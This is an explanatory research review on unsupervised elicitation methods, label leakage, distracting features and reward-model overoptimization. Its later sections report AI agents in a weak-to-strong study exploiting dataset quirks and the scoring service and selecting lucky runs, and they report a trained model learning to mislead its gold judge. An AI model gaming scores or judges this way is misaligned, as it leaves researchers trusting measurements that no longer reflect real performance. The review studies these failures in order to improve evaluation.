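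Untrained accuracy matters most on the author-gender task. The original figures were about 65% with no examples and 80% with gold labels. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% and 78%, which shrinks the gap to recover from about 15 points to 3. They suspect that the prompt explains part of the discrepancy. A method that scored 74% would have recovered about 60% of the original gap, but would have scored below the 75% they measured with no examples.

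### A consistency rule that contains the answers

ICM's paper describes the consistency rule for TruthfulQA as "two different answers cannot both be true". Shrivastava and colleagues found that the rule actually used depends on the gold labels. It requires two answers to the same question to get the same label if their gold labels match, and opposite labels if they don't.

One question is about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government. The answer key marks London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as false. Under the rule, all four must have the same label, so a model confident that Rome is wrong will also mark Saint Petersburg wrong, even if it would have been unsure about that answer alone. Labeling all four true is also easy to reject because the answers contradict one another.

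The leak probably explains only part of ICM's result on TruthfulQA. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule, and the leak with it, accuracy fell only moderately. Still, a method that uses this rule isn't fully unsupervised, and nobody could supply the rule for a real hard task. The simpler bootstrapping method used the same rule on TruthfulQA, so its score has the same problem.

### Trouble repeating the search

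Shrivastava and colleagues also ran ICM's official code, with settings its creators confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. On author gender, it peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Stopping at the peak would be cheating, because finding the peak requires gold labels. Other researchers told the team of similar problems.

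The failures don't show that the original results were wrong. Wen's team had also been suspicious of those results, so they repeated the experiment with the labels removed from the data file, and a colleague reproduced the findings on a Claude model with separate code. Alizadeh and colleagues also got accurate labels from ICM on their moral datasets. But a method that works for some teams and collapses for others is risky on a task without labels, where a collapse would go unnoticed.

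ICM also takes a lot of computing. To test one new label, the model has to process every item labelled so far, so labelling ten times as many items takes about a hundred times as much computing. Labelling 256 items with Llama 3.1 70B took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes.

### What is left of the claim to match gold labels

With training sets of about 2,000 items, unsupervised labels can bring these models close to the accuracy they reach with gold labels. A second team reproduced this finding with simpler methods. The finding is no longer evidence for ICM in particular, because bootstrapping with a consistency rule does about as well.

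The match also depends on how many gold labels the ceiling model gets. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled training items as the original experiments used. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained on about 30,000 items, accuracy with gold labels rose by about 10 points. The unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Nobody has tested ICM itself at this size. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, where rewards that a model computes from its own outputs had scaling limits but remained useful on small datasets.

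On GSM8K, the untrained model scored about 48% and ICM scored 77.0%, which recovers 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a ceiling of 78.1%. If more gold labels raise the ceiling to 88%, the same ICM score recovers about 72% of the gap.

The right ceiling depends on the purpose. Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger training runs teach the model something new instead of eliciting what it already knows. If so, the small training set is the fairer comparison for an elicitation method. A developer who has 30,000 reliable labels would still be better off using them. On a task where people can't produce reliable labels, neither ceiling exists. The Claude assistant experiments don't settle which ceiling is right, because they measured success with a reward model's scores.

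Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, treat ICM and bootstrapping as closely related to a search for the set of answers that is jointly most probable under the pretrained model. They prove a worst-case guarantee on accuracy for this kind of search when it is combined with some true labels. The guarantee is tightest when the model's predictions are closest to the truth, which suggests that unsupervised labels should work best in those cases. Because the supervision comes from pretraining, the jointly most probable answers will include any widespread and consistent mistake in the training text. None of the four benchmarks tests this well. TruthfulQA comes closest because it asks about common misconceptions, but people have already identified and corrected these in writing.

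### Contrast-consistent search and conspicuous features

The older method in the comparison, CCS, shows why the choice of dataset matters so much. It takes pairs such as "Is grass green? Yes" and "Is grass green? No" and trains a probe on the model's activations. For each pair, the probe outputs two probabilities, p and q. Training minimises

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q, 1 − p, 1 − q)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when the probe is confident, so outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

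The formula doesn't refer to truth, so a probe can also get a low loss by detecting any other feature that one half of each pair has and the other lacks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features satisfy the method's consistency requirement. They concluded that unsupervised methods of this kind seem to find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations.

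Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, ran CCS on nine datasets with the same Llama 2 model, from 30 random starting points each. Average accuracy was 100% on comparisons of numbers, 99% on statements about cities, 87% on film reviews, and 71% and 54% on two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another. On the first of those two, accuracy varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 14 points), and reading the activations one token later raised the average to 85%. Someone who tested only the number, city and film-review datasets would have concluded that CCS finds truth reliably.

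Schouten and Bloem then trained probes on one term of the loss at a time, using five datasets on which the full method did well. The consistency term alone gave 60 to 70%, while the confidence term alone gave 81 to 100%, almost as good as the full method. They found the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary most. In carefully matched pairs, the intended feature is often one of those directions, so much of the method's success on these datasets comes from how the researchers built the pairs.

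In the comparison with ICM, the researchers helped CCS by using gold labels to choose the best layer and the better of the two directions. But CCS trained only a probe, while ICM trained or prompted a whole model. When Shrivastava and colleagues built a probe based on ICM's idea of mutual predictability, it did about as well as CCS on the few datasets they tried. So some of ICM's lead may come from using the whole model rather than from a better search objective.

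### LIAR: two labels for the same statements

Canavan and colleagues tested a range of methods on data where truth isn't the most conspicuous feature. Their clearest example is LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has two uncorrelated labels, one for whether it is factually correct and one for whether it is politically left-wing or right-wing. The researchers used one prompt asking whether the statement is factually correct and another asking whether it is left-wing.

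Every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones when the prompt asked about politics, and nearly every method's answers still did when the prompt asked about facts. The only exceptions were ensembles built from principal component analysis (PCA), which combine many of the directions in which the activations vary most. The other unsupervised methods had found the same feature both times, so they look successful only when scored against the political labels.

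The invented figures below show how the two scores relate for a method that follows politics on some statements and the facts on the rest, assuming each label is evenly split.

| Share of statements on which the method follows politics | Accuracy on factual labels | Accuracy on political labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| 40% | 80% | 70% |
| 70% | 65% | 85% |
| All | 50% | 100% |

In the third row, the political labels show that the method mostly predicts politics rather than truth. A researcher who had only the factual labels might read the 65% as a weak but real ability to elicit truth, and try to improve it with more data. In the last row, the political score shows that the method also predicts the political labels instead of the factual ones. The 50% accuracy on the facts could still mean that the model doesn't know them. To find out, a researcher can compare the method's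 accuracy with that of a probe trained on the factual labels.

The lack of correlation between the two labels also matters. If the factual and political labels agreed on 70% of the statements, a method that predicted only the political label would score 70% on the factual one. Many benchmarks could have an unmeasured correlation like this, because most have only one label.

In a more controlled test, Canavan and colleagues took pairs of GSM8K solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a distracting feature to one solution in each pair, chosen at random. Adding a sentence in which a professor endorses one of the answers lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense changed it by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion stands out most to the model.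 This explanation fits the results, but it isn't based on a separate measurement of how much each feature stands out.

The third test used comments from news sites, each labelled for toxicity and for sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapping gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels. The PCA ensembles, which had been the best method for separating facts from politics on LIAR, failed on this test, as the summary in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out.

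The feature a model picks up can also change during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested successive saved copies of the open model OLMo 3. The prompts gave examples of obvious truths and obvious falsehoods, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, and then asked about surprising ones, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. The models repeatedly switched between answering by what is true and answering by what sounds true. In a related test, the answers to the example sums happened to run 1, 2, 3, and the model could either continue the sequence or do the next sum. The larger model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ten common datasets stayed stable throughout, so the switches did not show up in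 those results.

### Unbalanced training sets

Canavan and colleagues also varied the proportion of correct solutions in the GSM8K training set from 0% to 100% and measured how well each method ranked correct solutions above wrong ones.

They expected CCS and the simple PCA probe to fail at both extremes. Both methods first group the inputs by whether they end in "True" or "False", then subtract each group's average activation from the inputs in that group. If every solution is wrong, every input ending in "True" is a false statement and every input ending in "False" is a true one. Subtracting the averages should then remove the information about truth along with the information about the final word.

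Both probes did at least as well as with balanced data when every training solution was wrong, but much worse when every solution was correct. Only the second result was expected, and the researchers don't explain the first. Wrong solutions may differ in how wrong they look to the model, leaving some variation in truth after the subtraction, while correct solutions resemble each other more. Researchers can't predict the effect of imbalance from the proportion of true items alone.

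The GSM8K result did not carry over to a more realistic task, distinguishing safe from harmful command sequences. The metric for this task is AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Training data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-hard probe, Llama 3.1 70B | Labelled comparisons of numbers | 0.87 |
| Easy-to-hard probe, Llama 3.1 8B | Labelled comparisons of numbers | 0.67 |
| CCS, Llama 3.1 8B | Unlabelled sequences, half of them safe | 0.75 |
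| All other methods, both models | Unlabelled sequences, 99% or 100% of them safe | 0.75 at most |

Class imbalance can't affect the easy-to-hard probe, because the probe trains only on statements such as "72 is larger than 61". It was clearly the best method with the larger model, but with the smaller model it did worse than CCS trained on balanced data. A comparison using one model and one class balance could therefore have favoured either method.

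The unsupervised methods were weak even when half of the sequences were safe, so imbalance was not the only difficulty. The researchers attribute this weakness partly to other conspicuous features, such as length.

### Questions with no right answer

A real hard task may include questions that are ambiguous or beyond the model, and a good method should give them middling scores. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about what people ought to do, for instance on gun ownership. They measured relative confidence, the share of the variation in all the scores that comes from variation among the mathematics scores:

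relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(difference in means)²]

G stands for the mathematics scores and P for the political ones. Relative confidence is 100% if a method gives right solutions +1, wrong solutions −1 and every political claim 0. It is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. It is close to zero if the method only separates mathematics from politics, because the difference in means then dominates.

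Some methods ranked mathematical solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence of 60% or more. They failed in different ways. CCS mostly separated the two kinds of question. Bootstrapping did well on mathematics but ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Accuracy on mathematics alone would not have revealed either problem.

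The labels in this test also depend on judgement. The researchers decided that the political claims have no correct answer, and they used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the claims to ensure this. The team acknowledges that mixing school mathematics with politics also makes the two groups unusually easy to tell apart. A test with questions on a single subject, some answerable and some not, would be harder to build but closer to real use.

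### Ensembles and mixed training

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to combine 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least some would detect truth. In one version, each probe in turn labelled the training set, and they reversed its sign if its labels disagreed with the current majority on more than half the items. In another, they gave more weight to the probes that did best on an easy labelled dataset. The second remedy was to train a single probe jointly on the CCS loss and easy labelled examples, so that the easy examples would steer it away from irrelevant features.

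Both helped in some cases, as the PCA ensembles did on LIAR, but not reliably. Rescaling the probes so that no single one dominated made the ensembles worse on the professor test. An ensemble can also perform worse on data without distractions. One that did relatively well at giving uncertain predictions for political claims was worse than other methods at ranking mathematical solutions.

The stress tests did not include ICM, weak-to-strong training, or any method that fine-tunes the whole model. Bootstrapping is a reasonable stand-in for ICM, since the two produced labels of similar accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, but the news-site comments show that a distracting feature can affect even closely related methods differently.

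### What a benchmark paper should report about its labels

A reader needs enough detail about the labels to see what else could have produced the scores before they can judge a comparison of elicitation methods. The following items are easy to report because the researchers usually have the information already.

- The origin of the gold labels, separately for training and test data: who or what produced them, how many people judged each item, how often they agreed, and which items the team discarded. If a model checked or rewrote anything, the paper should name it.

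- Every point at which a method used a gold label, including the choice of layer, direction, prompt or stopping point, and any consistency rule. One test for a hidden leak is whether someone could apply the rule to a new, unlabelled item.

- Accuracy with no examples in the prompt, with a few randomly labelled examples, and with gold labels, in percentage points as well as shares of a gap. The first two figures need no training and show how much of an improvement comes from explaining the task.

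- The number of gold labels behind the ceiling, and ideally the ceiling's accuracy at several sizes. If accuracy is still rising at the largest size, the paper shouldn't call it an upper limit.

- The proportion of each label in the training data, with results for at least one unbalanced set that resembles the intended use. For a detector of rare violations, that means a training set with few or none.

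- Scores against at least one competing label, such as length, tone, political leaning or the opinion of someone in the prompt. If the dataset has no such label, simple features like length are easy to compute, and a model can supply rough labels for others. The paper should also give the correlation between the competing label and the gold one.

- The treatment of items without a clear answer. Dropping them makes accuracy easier to interpret but prevents any test of whether the method is overconfident.

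- The exact model checkpoint and the spread of results over random starting points. An average of 71% means something different if individual runs range from near chance to near perfect.

Researchers should also publish each method's prediction for every item. Others can then score the same predictions against corrected labels, or against a feature nobody had thought to measure, without repeating the experiment.

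## What happens when a method is optimised against its label?

At first, the true result usually improves along with the score. If the optimisation continues, the score keeps rising while the true result levels off or falls, because more and more of the top-scoring outputs score well through the label's mistakes. A milder version happens when researchers try many methods and keep the one with the best score. Both problems can occur even when the proxy is highly accurate on ordinary outputs.

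### How selection finds a label's mistakes

Suppose a judge grades 99% of a model's answers correctly but gives its highest marks to the other 1%, which sound impressive and are wrong. A researcher who checks answers at random will rarely find one of these. But if the researcher samples several answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest mark, the chance of keeping a wrong answer is 10% with 10 samples, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500, even though the judge is as accurate as before. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because each step makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that this doesn't require the optimiser to represent the judge's weakness, only to keep high-scoring outputs.

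The result of optimisation therefore depends on how accurate the proxy is among the outputs it scores highest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach this conclusion in *Chasing the Tail* from a theoretical analysis of reward models. A team that plans to optimise against a judge learns more if experts grade the outputs the judge scores highest than if they grade a random sample.

Even errors without any pattern inflate the winner's score. If true quality and the label's noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution, then

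expected true quality = average + (score − average) × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

When the noise in a proxy score varies as much as true quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above the mean is, on average, only 1 point better than the mean. Higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so this kind of noise alone can't make true quality fall. A fall requires another cause, such as answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation will then push answers past the length at which that was true.

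Choosing between methods inflates scores in the same way. Suppose a team tests 50 variants of a method on 200 items, every variant has a true accuracy of 70%, and their errors are independent. The highest-scoring variant will score about 77% by luck. In a weak-to-strong experiment with 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, those 7 extra points would add about 0.35 to the PGR.

### A reward model in the role of the truth

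Measuring how the true result changes during optimisation takes a very large number of trusted labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimised a language model against each proxy. This let them score the results with both the proxy and the gold model at every stage.

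They optimised in two ways: by picking the best of n answers, and by reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best of n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the distribution of answers from the original model's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. For the best of n answers, that divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α reflects how much early optimisation helps, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's mistakes reduce the gain.

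The first formula describes a parabola, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Losing the whole gain would require choosing the best of about 24 million. Reinforcement learning has to move the model further for the same effect, but the distance keeps growing during training, so a long run can go well past the peak.

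Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced its later decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point didn't raise the peak gold score in these experiments and had much the same effect as stopping optimisation early.

A synthetic truth like this produces a complete curve inexpensively and isolates the mistakes a proxy makes when it learns from someone's labels. It can't show whether the labels match what people want, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. The gold model and the proxies were all built on GPT-3, so they probably had more in common than a reward model has with a human rater. Gao and colleagues also didn't expect their models to be able to actively manipulate the proxy, and they warned that the curves might no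 longer hold once models could.

### Later experiments

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only about 40% over that range. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but linear growth did not fit at all. Their theory also gives a stopping rule, under which the permitted divergence from the original model should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They haven't yet tested either result with human preferences.

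The rise and fall also appears when a model judge grades answers against a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of health questions. Both scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

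Yang and colleagues rely on the curves moving in opposite directions rather than on the gap between the two judges, which proves little because one judge may be stricter. A constant bias in either judge couldn't cause the opposite movement, but they acknowledge that a gold judge whose errors change along with the answers could.

Their remedy is to leave out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model can't rely on any one of them. With half left out, the gold score late in training was 2 points higher on medicine and 7 higher on science. The peak scores rose by only 0.3 and 2.3 points, so a team that stopped at the peak would need the remedy much less, but finding the peak requires trusted labels during the run.

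*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide when to stop training without a second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the method compares the probability the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities grow closer as the model learns the rubric. In all four main training runs, they were closest within 100 steps of when a panel of three stronger judges gave its highest score.

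The quality of the training judge made a large difference in those runs. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, that share grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

### When the gold judge is wrong too

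A synthetic ground truth can also fail under optimisation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately. When models were trained against the judges that didn't reason, they followed the familiar pattern in which the training judge's scores rise while the gold judge's scores eventually fall. This happened at every judge size, though later with larger judges.

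The gold judge's scores kept rising for models trained against the reasoning judges, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that one of these models had learned to mislead the gold judge instead of doing the task. Its outputs also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which a different judge, GPT-4.1, compares pairs of answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained in this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on creative writing. A researcher who saw only the two sets of scores would have concluded that the training had worked very well and that an independent judge had confirmed it.

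The small judges' ordinary accuracy did not predict how differently the models trained against them would perform. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, a judge that used a rubric but didn't reason scored 89.7, and a reasoning judge scored 89.3. Models trained against the reasoning judge learned to get high scores from the gold judge, but those trained against the non-reasoning judge scored poorly.

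Accuracy can also understate how useful a judge is for training. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that a checklist-based judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but trained better models. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), using a model judge to pick the best of several answers consistently gave better answers. Modest selection with a decent judge is often worthwhile, but a team needs a trusted label to know when it has optimised too far.

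### Nine agents optimising one score

Elicitation methods can themselves be optimised. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels, using PGR as the score. The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers built three testbeds with known answers.

| Testbed | Training and ordinary test data | Out-of-distribution test data | PGR of the agents' best method |
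|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: which reply is better? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 | 0.97 |
| Mathematics: is this solution correct? | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competition problems | 0.94 |
| Code: is this program correct? | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO | 0.47 |

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat testbed, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same testbed for a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started from a different vague suggestion, and they shared their findings and code. They had no access to the labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked and receive a PGR. Their best method reached 0.97. Another, which reached 0.93, used contrast-consistent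 search to decide which of the supervisor's labels to trust.

The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and code, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary published in April, reports that the best method scored 0.47 on code, still double what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. That method relied heavily on the student's own untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code.

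The team tried one method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with a dataset of chat preferences. It improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full study identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat testbed. If the full study is right, this result isn't a test of the 0.97 method. Wen and colleagues attribute the result to weak signals from the base model, which they had asked only for a one-letter choice between two answers. They suspect that a better way of asking would have helped.

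### Shortcuts that survived the out-of-distribution test

The agents also found ways to score well without eliciting anything. On the mathematics testbed, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On code, the researchers had collected programs from many models so that no single model's style would reveal which programs were correct. One agent grouped the programs by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. Agents wrote and ran their own tests on the programs, which is a sensible way to check code but uses neither the supervisor's labels nor the student's knowledge. They also exploited the scoring service.

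The out-of-distribution tests didn't expose the shortcuts, because methods that used them scored well there too. An out-of-distribution test catches a shortcut only if the change in the data stops the shortcut from working. These shortcuts probably still worked because the tests changed the problems but not how the researchers had built the datasets. Models often agree on the right answer to a competition problem, just as they do on an easier one, and a program's style can still identify its author when the task is harder.

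None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and the agents found new ones after each fix. The team disqualified the entries it caught using exploits. It also ran the main search only on the chat testbed, which was harder to exploit, and used mathematics and code only to check whether ideas transferred.

Repeated scoring was also a problem. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model from many random starting points, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions turned their test set into a validation set, which is used for making choices. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was very tight, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. The results on mathematics and code are therefore better evidence for the best method than its 0.97 on chat, although adjusting the settings may have reintroduced a little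 selection.

### A limited budget of labels

*Inverse Rubric Optimization*, a test for agents that the research group Fulcrum published in June 2026, gives an agent a fixed number of labels. The agent has to discover what scores well with a model judge whose rubric is hidden. It submits a way of producing outputs, such as a prompt for another model, and the judge scores a batch of the results. Each score uses up one label. At the end, the judge scores the agent's final version on inputs held out from the search.

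In Fulcrum's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 improved a prompt that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 used to write poems, and another copy of Opus 4.6 judged the poems. When agents were given more labels, they used more of them but a smaller share of the total. Forcing them to use nearly all their labels helped little, because they used the rest to rescore old prompts in large batches. Telling the agent that a near-perfect prompt existed helped more. For GPT-5.5 with 1,000 labels, that hint raised the final score from 0.13 to 0.41 on a normalised scale. The number of labels available is therefore a poor measure of how hard an agent has optimised, and a comparison of methods should also report how many labels each one used.

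The held-out inputs prevent an agent from winning with a prompt that works only on the examples it practised on. They don't protect against the judge's mistakes, because the same judge gives the final score using the same rubric. That is acceptable here because the judge's preferences are the ground truth by definition, but on a real hard task it would reward an agent for learning the judge's errors.

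### Separate labels for choosing and testing

The most basic precaution is to choose a method with one set of labels and test it on another. A judge can overfit just as a model can. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers tuned a judge on 15 code repositories until it matched human labels on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, it matched 51.9%. If the 54 included the original 15 and the judge again matched 80% of those, it matched about 41% of the other 39.

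The rule also applies to choosing when to stop training. *Autorubric* (2026) scored a model every five steps on the same 81 prompts and reported the best of ten checkpoints, which scored 0.795. The paper notes that repeated measurements on the data used for selection are not independent confirmation.

Keeping half of the trusted labels for the final test makes the accuracy estimate less precise. With a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 3.2 points on 200 labels and 4.6 points on 100. The final set can also be used only once, because a team that sees the result, changes the method and tests again has begun to choose methods by their scores on that set.

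### A different kind of label for the final test

Fresh items don't help if the final label has the same errors as the label used for optimisation. Changing the judge may not be enough either, as shown by the outputs that did well with both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Changing what the judge has to decide can be more effective.

Mahmoud and colleagues took a medical model trained with their stronger judge and asked three leading models to compare it with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A more accurate judge would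 have followed the same unbalanced rubric more closely.

A second kind of label costs more per item. The gold judge in *Rubric Dropout* cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, so the team could afford to use it only at intervals. At $16 per judgement, the rate for the lawyers in JudgmentBench, 300 human comparisons would cost about $4,800 and give a win rate accurate to within about 6 percentage points. When the two labels conflict, researchers also have to decide which quality they care about, since some users may prefer the longer and more complete answer. Reading a few dozen of the highest-scoring outputs costs almost nothing by comparison, and it is how Liu and colleagues discovered what their model had learned.

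### Datasets outside the search

The shortcuts in the weak-to-strong study came from how the researchers assembled the data, so only data assembled differently could expose them. Wen and colleagues recommend searching on several datasets at once and then testing the result on entirely new ones. The problems in the new datasets should come from a different source, and different models or people should write the candidate answers.

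This precaution takes more labelling and computing than the others. Each new dataset needs gold labels, and measuring PGR means training the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model again. Each fine-tuning run took under two hours with the small models in the study, but production models need far more computing. A poor result can also be hard to interpret. When the second method failed on code, the cause could have been overfitting to chat data or the student's weaker knowledge of code, and finding out which takes further experiments. If the team then repairs the method, it needs another new dataset to test the repair.
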